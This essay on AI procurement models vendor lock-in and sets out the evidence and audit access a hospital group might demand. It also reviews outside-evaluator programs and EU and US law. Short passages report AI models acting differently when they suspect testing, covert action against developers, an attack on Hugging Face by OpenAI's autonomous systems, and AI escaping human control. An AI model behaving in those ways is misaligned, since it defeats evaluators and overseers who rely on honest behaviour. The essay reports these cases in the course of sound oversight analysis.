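The provider moves first. It chooses how easy to make the system to check (auditability, t) and how much work to do to make harm less likely (mitigation, e). The buyer sees both choices and decides whether to adopt the system. If it does, it also chooses how closely to monitor the system (m). Harm may then occur, and the regulator can penalise the provider if there is usable evidence.

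With no mitigation, the chance of harm is θ. Each unit of mitigation lowers it by one unit, so the chance of harm is q = θ − e, and it can't fall below zero. The chance that evidence emerges is p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm), which rises with auditability and with monitoring. If the buyer adopts the system, the payoffs are:

Provider: B − kₜt²/2 − kₑe²/2 − λF × q × (p + Δ)

Buyer: V − I − kₘm²/2 − κ × q × (1 − p × δ/(1 + s))

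B is what the sale is worth to the provider. The next two terms are the costs of auditability and mitigation, which rise faster as the provider does more of each. The last term is the expected penalty. λF sets its size, and Δ is the extra exposure from independent audits that the provider doesn't control. For the buyer, V is the value of the system, I is the cost of integrating it, and κ is the damage harm would do. The constants α and β set how strongly auditability and monitoring raise the chance of evidence.

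Burnat and Davidson model lock-in with the fraction δ/(1 + s), which they call effective recourse. This is the share of the damage that a buyer with evidence can recover, where s is the buyer's switching cost. A buyer with no switching cost (s = 0) recovers the full share δ. At s = 1 the buyer recovers half of δ, and at s = 9 a tenth. They assumed this formula to express the idea that a complaint carries less weight when the buyer can't leave. The scale of s is also arbitrary, so its values aren't dollar amounts.

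The solution starts with the buyer, who moves last. It increases its monitoring until the cost of a little more equals the extra recovery it would bring:

kₘm = κ × q × δ/(1 + s) × β × exp(−αt − βm)

A higher switching cost makes the right-hand side smaller, so the buyer monitors less. Evidence is worth little to a buyer that can't do much with it.

The provider anticipates this. Burnat and Davidson assume that the buyer adopts any system whose auditability reaches a floor, t₀, set by procurement rules or certification. Going beyond the floor would cost the provider money and make penalties more likely, so it chooses exactly t = t₀. Its mitigation is:

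e = (λF/kₑ) × (H + Δ), up to a maximum of θ, where H = 1 − exp(−αt₀ − βm)/(1 + βm)

Mitigation therefore rises with the size of the penalty and with the provider's exposure to being caught. H is slightly larger than p because mitigation benefits the provider in a second way. When there is less harm to find, the buyer monitors less and gathers less evidence against the provider.

A higher switching cost reduces monitoring, which leaves less evidence. Less evidence lowers the expected penalty, so the provider does less mitigation. Auditability stays at the minimum throughout. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance, meaning that the provider meets the visible requirement while doing less safety work than would be best for society.

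### The worked example

Burnat and Davidson's example sets θ to 0.6, the floor to 0.2 and the other constants to 1. The best outcome for society is then full mitigation, e = 0.6. The table adds two cases that apply their equations to new values.

| Case | Switching cost s | Audit exposure Δ | Floor t₀ | Monitoring m | Mitigation e | Expected harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in | 9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 | Burnat and Davidson |
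| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 | Burnat and Davidson |
| Easier switching and strong independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | Burnat and Davidson |
| No switching cost | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 | Own calculation |
| High lock-in, higher floor | 9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.19 | Own calculation |

Cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 lowers expected harm by about a quarter, and eliminating it entirely lowers harm only to 0.21. Even a buyer that can switch for free gets about two-thirds of the best level of mitigation, because the provider still pays only for harm that leaves evidence. Burnat and Davidson therefore describe lock-in as amplifying a problem that can exist without it.

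Independent audit has a much larger effect. The example uses an audit exposure of 1, but Burnat and Davidson calculate that about 0.42 would be enough for full mitigation at any switching cost. The switching cost doesn't matter at that level because the buyer has nothing left to monitor once the provider has removed all the harm.

The last row may matter most to a buyer, because it changes a term the buyer can set before signing. The buyer is as locked in as in the first row but has insisted on a minimum auditability of 0.5 instead of 0.2. Expected harm falls to 0.19, slightly lower than with no switching cost at all. By the same calculation, a minimum of about 0.92 would remove the harm completely. However, the sale has to be worth more to the provider for it to accept a higher minimum. The sale must be worth more than 0.12 for a minimum of 0.2, 0.29 for 0.5, and 0.60 for 0.92. Auditability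 here means how easy checking actually is, so more documentation would count only if it helped somebody find faults.

### How far to trust the model

Burnat and Davidson chose the constants for illustration and did not fit them to data, so the directions of the effects deserve more confidence than their sizes. The figure of a quarter less harm is not a forecast. Burnat and Davidson suggest testing the directions by checking, for example, whether buyers monitor more closely after a new rule makes it easier to switch providers.

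Harm disappears completely under the assumed formula because every unit of mitigation removes the same amount. If the first fixes were the easy ones and each later fix achieved less, as seems likely for software, harm would shrink without reaching zero. Burnat and Davidson expect the mechanism to hold under many other formulas, though the thresholds would change.

The buyer's adoption rule is also odd, because the buyer can see how much mitigation the provider has done but checks only whether auditability reaches the floor. If the buyer instead refused any system without full mitigation, complying would cost the provider 0.20 in total by the same equations, compared with 0.12 in the high lock-in case. Any provider that valued the sale at more than 0.20 would agree, and the harm would disappear without an auditor or a change in switching costs. Part of the problem in the model therefore arises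 because the buyer doesn't bargain over mitigation, even though it can see it. Real buyers usually can't see mitigation directly, which makes the adoption rule more reasonable than it looks and gives them a good reason to seek evaluation access.

The model covers a single period and a single provider. The provider chooses its mitigation before the buyer adopts the system and can't cut back later, whereas a real provider updates the system and moves engineers to other work while the contract runs. Allowing for that would probably make lock-in more harmful. Reputation and competition, which the model omits, could make it less harmful. Everyone in the model also knows the underlying risk, θ, so the provider has no private test results to reveal or hide, and unravelling can't occur.

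The model also simplifies by letting the buyer recover some of its losses without subtracting that payment from the provider's payoff. If the provider did pay, solving the same equations again gives expected harm in the example of 0.35 at a switching cost of 9 and 0.07 at zero, compared with 0.37 and 0.21 in the table. The ability to leave would then make far more difference to safety than it does in the published figures.

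### Audits that lead to no penalty

The provider's payoff multiplies the audit exposure by the size of the penalty. If the penalty is zero, the provider does no mitigation and expected harm stays at 0.6, however thorough the audit is. Halving the penalty assumed in the example raises the audit exposure needed for full mitigation from 0.42 to 1.02, which is more than even an auditor who caught every fault could provide.

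An audit may thus have little of the effect the model attributes to independent audits if only the buyer and the provider see its findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses evaluators who work inside AI companies, considers publishing nothing about a review. Secrecy may make developers more willing to host evaluators, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the developer fixed the problems they found. Publication also faces obstacles. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined 12 providers' safety policies and found that none committed to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

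A buyer can impose some of the penalty itself if its contract lets it keep part of the fee or claim damages when an audit finds a serious fault. The provider can then be penalized even if no regulator sees the findings. Without such terms, the hospital group can only threaten to leave, and after integration the provider knows the group won't.

A private audit would still have a use that Burnat and Davidson's model leaves out. In the model, the buyer values evidence only for the money it can recover, but a hospital that learns its system ranks elderly patients too low can have a nurse read their letters first. It can do this even if it is locked in and the provider never fixes the fault. Because the audit is private, other hospitals with the same system would go on trusting the ranking.

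## Choosing which evidence and access to require

Evaluation access can mean anything from a folder of test reports to the model's trained parameters. The hospital group has to choose what to require before it signs, since it probably can't get everything, and it would learn little about referral letters from some of the kinds of access that are hardest to get. The table splits the provider's $0.45 million cost of access into seven parts, again with invented amounts.

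| Evidence or access | What it can tell the group | Cost to the provider, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and test reports | What the provider tested and found | 0.02 |
| The group's own tests | How the system ranks the group's letters | 0.10 |
| Logs | What the system did in live use | 0.08 |
| Notice of model changes | Whether earlier test results still apply | 0.09 |
| Incident records | What has gone wrong at other sites | 0.03 |
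| Third-party audit | Whether the provider's claims survive an outside check | 0.08 |
| Internals and training data | Why the system fails and what it learned from | 0.05 |

These amounts cover staff time, storage and computing, but not L, the business the provider might lose elsewhere because of the evidence. Incident records take little work to copy, yet a provider may resist handing them over more than anything else on the list.

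### Documents and test reports

Documents are the easiest evidence to request because the provider has usually written most of them already, and the law in some markets requires some of them. A buyer can learn from them what the system is for, which tests the provider ran and which weaknesses the provider knows about. But the provider chose the test data, the settings and what to include.

Even a detailed document can fail to support its conclusion. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Some of that evidence came from a small internal survey, and Anthropic's summary counted a missing answer as a negative one. Other evidence persuaded METR, including its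 own evaluations, which most buyers could not have run.

Documents are more useful to a reader who can ask questions about them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists material from a previous review that METR also drew on, including five passages that the public version of Anthropic's report left out, a draft of an internal review and responses to more than two dozen questions. The hospital group could also ask for written answers, along with results for each patient group. It should also get a list of every test the provider ran, including those whose results the provider won't share, so it can at least see what is missing.

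Providers may object that their test methods are trade secrets. They also have reason to keep test questions private, since a model trained on leaked questions will score well without being any better. A confidentiality agreement and a read-only data room should address most of these concerns.

### Testing the system that staff will use

For a narrow task like ranking letters, the group will probably learn most from its own tests. It can take old letters whose urgency clinicians already know, remove the patients' names, and compare the system's ranking with the clinicians'.

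Suppose the group fears that the system ranks 10 per cent of urgent letters about elderly patients too low, against 5 per cent for younger patients. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the group needs about 435 urgent letters about patients in each age group, or 870 in total. The system's answers may vary, so each letter is run five times, which makes 4,350 queries. At 800 tokens a letter and an assumed $5 per million tokens, reading them would cost about $17. Nearly all of the 0.10 in the table therefore pays for setting up the tests and for staff to help with them, so the price of computing is a poor reason to refuse.

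A small test can find no errors even when the system makes enough of them to matter. If the system handles 300 urgent letters without a mistake, its true error rate could still be about 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a group that receives 20,000 urgent letters a year would have about 200 of them ranked too low. The group's tests will also miss any kind of failure that nobody thought to include.

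These tests have to run on the production system, with the same model version, prompts, filters and data connections used for real letters. A vendor may demonstrate a stronger model than the one it installs, or the fault may lie in software that cuts off long letters before they reach the model. Test accounts can also get special treatment. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory tests and lowered their emissions during them, a practice that US regulators exposed in 2015. Recent AI models often infer that they may be being tested, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which this awareness affected their behaviour.

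The system can run silently for a month before launch, ranking incoming letters while clinicians work as usual, which brings the test closer to real conditions. After launch, staff can add a few invented letters to the queue each week, provided they remove them before anyone books an appointment.

Providers can fairly object that heavy automated testing can slow the service for other customers or look like an attack, and that a competitor could use the answers to train a copy of the model. The group can agree to name its testers, schedule large runs in advance and not use the results to build a rival system.

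### Terms that forbid or discourage testing

A provider's standard terms may prohibit tests that its sales staff have encouraged. A ban on publishing benchmark results is an old example. Lawyers call it a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose unflattering comparison of databases in the 1980s led Oracle to adopt one. Hospitals can still test privately under such a clause, but they can't publish their results, so each may have to find the same fault for itself.

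Other terms restrict the testing itself. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 barred users from "automatically or programmatically" extracting data or output, reverse-engineering its models, and bypassing rate limits or safety measures. Read strictly, the first ban covers a script that submits 870 letters and saves the answers, and the last covers testing whether anyone can switch off a safety filter. Business contracts normally allow automated use, since an API is of little use without it, but they often still ban reverse engineering. It can be unclear whether that ban covers, for example, sending many versions of one letter to see which words raise its ranking.

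Such uncertainty can deter people even if the provider would never enforce the terms. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers promise not to sue researchers who test systems in good faith (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for the testing (a technical safe harbour).

A hospital needs the second promise more than most researchers do, because suspending its account could also stop the live service. It also has a contract to negotiate, so it doesn't have to wait for a general policy. The contract can list the tests the group may run, permit it to share the results with other hospitals and regulators, and override any conflicting online terms. If the vendor rents its model from a developer, that developer may have to waive the same bans.

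### Logs, model changes and incidents

The group can't learn from tests before launch how the system behaves on letters nobody anticipated. It needs logs for that, especially if the system also acts as an agent and books appointments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a useful standard called decision–action lineage, a record that links the source data to what the system retrieved, inferred, recommended, decided and did, and to the effect. In the hospital's case, someone should be able to follow a letter from its arrival, through the patient record the system consulted and the rank it assigned, to the appointment and any change a clinician made.

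The hospital can combine these logs with its knowledge of what happened to the patients, which the provider usually lacks. If the hospital checks how the system ranked letters for patients who turned out to have cancer, it may find faults that the provider could not. Logs are less useful for explaining why a letter was ranked where it was. They show that a letter came 40th and may include an explanation the model generated, but that explanation may not be the real reason.

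Providers worry that logs will reveal their prompts, or other customers' data if customers share a log. They can store each customer's records separately and let only an auditor see the prompts. The group should also be able to export its logs, since it may need them most after a dispute begins.

A model change can make logs and test results out of date. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked GPT-4 whether given numbers were prime. It was right 84 per cent of the time in March 2023 but only 51 per cent in June. Many developers now offer dated versions that stay the same until they are retired, but a vendor can still change its own prompts or filters around a fixed model.

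An average can also improve while some patients do worse. Suppose an update corrects 30 urgent letters that the old model had ranked too low, but ranks 20 others too low for the first time. Ten fewer letters are now ranked too low, but all 20 new mistakes could concern elderly patients. To discover this in time, the group needs advance notice and an evaluation window, a period in which both models run so that the buyer can test the new one before the old one is withdrawn. In *The urban right to AI*, a thesis on AI in city planning, Mushkani (2026) goes further and argues that cities should periodically re-commission their AI systems, much as they would a street.

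Notice takes 0.09 in the table because running two models costs money. Providers need to fix security holes without waiting for customers, so the contract can allow emergency changes with notice afterwards. A vendor that rents its model can promise notice only if the developer gives it notice. The group therefore needs a flow-down clause, which requires the direct supplier to bind its own suppliers to the same terms.

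Incident records can warn the group about faults it has not yet met. They are a bad way to compare providers, because ten misranked letters could come from ten thousand or ten million, and a hospital that checks carefully will report more errors than one that doesn't. Providers tend to object that the records identify other customers, or that early reports are often wrong and could help someone sue, but they can remove names and correct reports later. They can also state how many letters the system handled in the same period.

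### Audits and access to internals

An outside auditor can examine things that a provider won't show every customer. The value of its report depends on who chose and paid the auditor, what the auditor could see and what the provider removed. A policy official at the AI company Hugging Face said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Some risks have no good test yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that talk of "auditing" such claims is premature. Auditors can check for misranked letters more reliably, because clinicians can say which ones were urgent.

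Black-box access lets an auditor send queries and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is too little, because an auditor can try only a tiny share of possible inputs and gets little help in explaining a failure. Outside audits at the time often had little more. With white-box access to the model's parameters and internal calculations, auditors can work out which small changes to an input would cause a mistake, and can retrain the model slightly to reveal abilities that its safety training had hidden. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests.

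Later work focuses more on when evaluators get access and how much of the company they can examine. OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text the models produce while working, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. By September, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, was arguing in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests just before release come too late. Its example is an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, an attack that arose much earlier in development. Apollo also argued that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

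These arguments are about hidden or rare dangers in general-purpose models. A hospital that wants to know whether one system ranks its letters correctly can learn a great deal from queries alone, and few hospitals employ anyone who could use a model's parameters. Internals become useful when tests reveal a serious fault that nobody can explain. Training data could then show, for instance, whether the system learned from enough letters about elderly patients, or whether the provider tested it on letters also used for training. The provider could run either search itself under the auditor's supervision and hand over only the counts, which would keep other hospitals' patient data private.

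Providers have good reason to be careful with a model's parameters, because anyone who stole them could run the model. Evaluators can also become targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March and ran up substantial charges. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had accidentally exposed. They failed, and METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors work in secure rooms on the developer's premises, or run their methods through an interface that never releases the parameters. Both protect the model and only slightly reduce what the auditor can learn.

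### What Anthropic and OpenAI give outside evaluators

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions. Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly promised them editorial independence. The companies feared losing trade secrets to rivals. One person told Reuters that the information the companies most want to protect can be what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

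METR's first results under similar publication terms support this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had made redactions and describe the important ones. METR also made a disagreement with Anthropic public in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

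Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), even though the older terms governing it let Anthropic block publication altogether. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they probably had less confidential information to reveal. A buyer that negotiates deeper access for its auditor should therefore expect a harder negotiation over what the auditor may publish.

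OpenAI named four outside assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
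| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which don't let OpenAI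 ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says it doesn't have this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

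### Whether a buyer can obtain these reports

Anyone can read the published versions. The hospital group would need the developer's consent to see more, because the evaluator has presumably promised the developer confidentiality. The developer could give that consent in a contract. Software companies already show customers confidential security audits, such as SOC 2 reports, under non-disclosure agreements.

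A hospital group that buys through a vendor has little chance of getting the full text of a METR or Apollo report, though a government or a large cloud company might. It could more realistically ask its vendor to pass on each published report about the underlying model, along with the developer's account of what it has fixed. Even the full text would contain little about referral letters, since these evaluators study whether models deceive their developers or speed up AI research. The group would do better to use its bargaining power to get an audit of the product it is buying. It can also adopt a useful condition from the evaluators, which gives the auditor the right to disclose what it could not see and how that affected its conclusions.

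### Minimum lists for low-risk and high-risk uses

The next table lists the minimum evidence and access to require for two uses. In the low-risk use, the system drafts minutes of internal meetings, and staff who attended can correct them. The high-risk use is the referral system, where a mistake may delay treatment.

| Evidence or access | Low risk: drafting minutes | High risk: ranking referrals |
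|---|---|---|
| Documents | Intended uses, known faults and a summary of tests | Also a list of all tests, results by patient group and written answers to questions |
| Own tests | A trial on about 50 recordings | Hundreds of urgent letters per patient group on the production system, repeated after each significant change |
| Logs | Who used the system and when | An exportable record from each letter to the appointment |
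| Model changes | Notice when the change happens | Advance notice and an evaluation window |
| Incident records | Security breaches affecting the buyer's data | Also faults at other sites that could affect ranking |
| Third-party audit | An existing security audit | Also an independent audit of the ranking system that discloses its limits |
| Internals and training data | None | Supervised access for an auditor if a serious fault remains unexplained |

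If the provider won't accept the whole high-risk list, the group should give up access to internals first. It should keep its own tests, its logs and advance notice of changes, which will still help it find faults and work around them once it is locked in.

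## Access rights that the law already gives

The hospital group may not have to bargain for everything on that list, because in some industries the law already requires providers to hand over evidence or buyers to insist on it. European banks have the strongest rights, while American hospitals have weaker ones. On 28 December 2026, American hospitals will lose a right that matters for AI.

### How a legal right differs from a bargained one

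A buyer can sell an access right it bargained for, as the hospital group might have done when the provider offered a $1.7 million price cut in place of tests. When the law obliges a buyer to keep the right, patients at other hospitals don't depend on that buyer's willingness to turn down money.

A legal duty also stops a provider from refusing customers one at a time. Suppose ten hospital groups like this one use the system. A group that demands access on its own before signing gets it if the evidence would cost the provider less than 1.95 elsewhere. If the law requires all ten to have access, refusing would cost the provider all ten contracts, worth 24, while granting access to all ten would cost 4.5. The provider therefore grants access if the evidence would cost it less than 19.5 elsewhere. It might still prefer to quit the market if its system is so poor that most customers would leave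 on seeing the evidence. A clause that one large buyer writes into its own contracts, such as the US government's AI clause of 2026, puts this pressure only on companies that want that buyer's business.

Switching costs also matter less, because a hospital that must have access by law can't keep using a system without it. All of this depends on someone enforcing the law.

### Banks and their cloud providers

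When European banks began moving to the cloud, their supervisors expected them to keep the right to inspect suppliers. Cloud companies did not want many customers visiting their data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft "would just not accept that", one interviewee told Computer Weekly.

In 2017, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes guidance for banks and their national supervisors, proposed a compromise. Pinsent Masons' *EBA backs 'pooled audits' for banks in new cloud outsourcing guidance* explains that a bank could join a pooled audit with other customers of the same provider, or in some circumstances rely on certificates. The bank's contract with the provider still had to give regulators full access. The EBA's 2019 outsourcing guidelines kept the pooled option and told banks to secure written inspection and audit rights for their most important outsourced work.

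The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required similar terms since 17 January 2025. It covers banks, insurers and other financial firms that buy information and communication technology (ICT), and an AI model used over the internet would normally count as ICT. According to Hannes Snellman's *Managing of ICT third-party risk*, every ICT contract must oblige the provider to help when an incident occurs, either free or at a price fixed in advance.

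Contracts for services that support a critical or important function must also give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", along with the provider's full cooperation. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties may agree on another form of assurance. The contract must also set a transition period during which the provider keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere. For any ICT service, the bank must be able to terminate the contract if its monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter the service's performance, including material changes at the provider. A change in an AI model's behaviour after an update could well qualify.

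*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (European Commission, 2024) requires a bank to assess, before signing a contract, whether the provider consents to terms that make audits possible in practice, including on site. The bank may use the provider's certificates and audit reports, but over time it can't rely on them alone. It must check that they cover the right systems and are current, and it must keep the right to request a wider scope and run its own audits. It must also document, review and test an exit plan.

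DORA places these duties on the bank. It reaches most providers only through their contracts with banks, as Bird & Bird's *DORA* explains. The exceptions are providers that European supervisors designate as critical, which the supervisors can inspect directly. In November 2025 the supervisors named the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If any other provider refuses an audit clause and the bank signs anyway, the bank, not the provider, breaks the law. This creates a right only indirectly, but it makes the bank's threat to go elsewhere more believable.

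Cloud companies have changed their terms in response. Every bank has to ask for the same terms, so a provider saves money by drafting them once. Larger providers have written standard contracts for customers that must comply with DORA, according to the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse. The Dutch hosting company BIT publishes its own *DORA Addendum*.

Disputes continue. According to DORA's preamble, banks often struggled to enforce access and audit rights even when their contracts granted them. Mason Hayes & Curran's *DORA is here* advises financial firms to review their demands from the supplier's perspective first, so that they don't insist on terms that sophisticated providers are unlikely to accept. Many of those firms were changing existing contracts, so they were negotiating after they were locked in. Later in 2025 a Risk.net report, *Dora delay leaves EU banks fighting for their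 audit rights*, quoted a risk manager at a global bank who thought DORA "slightly too early for its time". At the time, supervisors had not yet named the critical providers. This evidence comes from lawyers, the trade press and one company with an interest in the matter, and none of them counted contracts. It supports the view that terms have improved, but gives little idea of how many banks could inspect a data centre today.

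Pooled audits address the cloud companies' complaint about the number of audits. Deutsche Börse helped start the best-known pool, the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, in 2017. Its members have jointly audited Microsoft and Google, and did their 2020 audit of Google remotely because of the pandemic. In the hospital example, an outside audit costs the provider 0.08. Separate audits by ten hospital groups would cost it 0.8. One joint audit that took twice as long as a single group's audit would cost it 0.16, and the groups could split the auditor's fee.

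A pooled audit covers what its members have in common. It could test a shared ranking model on elderly patients' letters, but it would probably miss a fault in one hospital's scanner that cuts off the last page. DORA also deals mainly with whether a service is secure and keeps running. Its audit right seems broad enough to cover a model's errors, but a bank could satisfy an auditor on every security control without anyone testing the model's decisions.

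### What the EU AI Act gives a deployer

The EU's AI Act places duties directly on providers, so a deployer can benefit from them without negotiating. The most useful duties apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many uses in hiring, education and access to essential services, as well as AI in certain regulated products.

The provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well the system performs for particular groups of people and how the deployer can collect and interpret its logs. If the provider finds that the system breaks the Act's rules, it must correct the fault and, where applicable, inform deployers.

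The Act also requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. This resembles a mandatory flow-down clause, although the Act leaves the parties to settle how much access is enough. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

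Makers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind many products, must give documentation to companies that build systems on those models. The documentation must describe what the model can and can't do, how to integrate it and what kinds of data went into it. The Act does not list safety test results among the required contents.

These duties have different starting dates. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that date. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

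| Duty under the AI Act | Who owes it | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use, and notice of corrections | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Written terms on information and technical access | Component supplier and system provider | Each other | Same dates as above |
| Documentation of a general-purpose model | Maker of the model | Companies that build systems on it | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on sale by then |
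| Summary of the content used for training | Maker of a general-purpose model | The public | Same dates as the documentation |

Some deployers will wait longer, because a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start is exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. The Omnibus clarified that selling a single unit before that date also exempts later units of the same model, so a provider that made its first sale in November 2027 could keep selling an unchanged system for years without the new instructions. The original Act also set a deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may help some public hospitals.

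If the hospital group were in the EU, it could not yet demand instructions for use under the AI Act, and it is unclear when it could. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, but ranking ordinary referral letters may not count. The system might instead be high-risk as a medical device, which would probably mean waiting until August 2028. The group would also have no direct claim to the model maker's documentation, because that goes to the vendor. It could ask the vendor to pass the documentation on and could read the public training summary. A hospital that built its own system on a general-purpose model could ask the maker for the documentation directly.

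Even after 2028, the Act will give deployers documents and notices but no right to run tests or send in an auditor. Authorities can demand the provider's technical file, and a deployer that receives poor instructions can complain to the authorities. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, warn that customers outside the EU may not get complete information from vendors because of intellectual property, security concerns or weak contracts. They also expect EU customers to pass the Act's requirements on to suppliers through questionnaires and audit clauses. They use the old start date of August 2026 for the high-risk rules, so that pressure may build more slowly than they suggest.

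### Leaving a cloud service under the Data Act

The EU's Data Act makes it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider. Since 12 September 2025, providers, including companies that sell software over the internet, have had to let a customer switch on no more than two months' notice. They must normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if they can justify the delay on technical grounds. They may charge no more than their own costs for the switch, and nothing from 12 January 2027. Some of these duties do not apply to a service built mostly for one customer.

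These rules, like free egress, would only slightly reduce the hospital group's switching cost of 4, because most of it is labour. The provider may also keep its trade secrets, and may still be able to charge a fee for ending a fixed contract early.

The Data Act helps with evidence because it lets customers take their data with them, including what they put into the service and what came out. A departing hospital should therefore be able to keep its letters and the rank the system gave each one. It could then compare the ranks with what happened to the patients, even if the provider had refused every request for tests.

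### American health-record software

U.S. hospitals had a similar problem with electronic health records long before they bought AI. *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (Koppel and Kreda, 2009) described contracts that made clinicians and hospitals liable for harm even when it came from a software fault the vendor knew about. The vendors reasoned that a trained clinician should catch any error before it reached a patient. Other clauses barred customers from telling anyone else about defects.

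The practice continued after it was publicized. Six years later, Darius Tahir of Politico obtained 11 contracts between hospitals and six large vendors, and ten of them had a clause that could keep large amounts of information secret. Hospitals that had spent years installing a system had little leverage to demand new terms.

The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 bars vendors that want federal certification for their health software from restricting what users communicate about its usability, its security or their experience with it, among other subjects. The 2020 regulations give the strongest protection to reports of adverse events and unsafe conditions made to government agencies and patient safety organisations. Vendors may still protect some intellectual property and keep unreleased software confidential. They may not enforce old clauses that break the rule, so hospitals that were already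 locked in gained the right to communicate without renegotiating their contracts.

The Cures Act rule addresses gag clauses but leaves liability to the contract. It also doesn't bind a company that sells AI but has no certified product. But certified software supports care at more than 96 per cent of US hospitals, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*.

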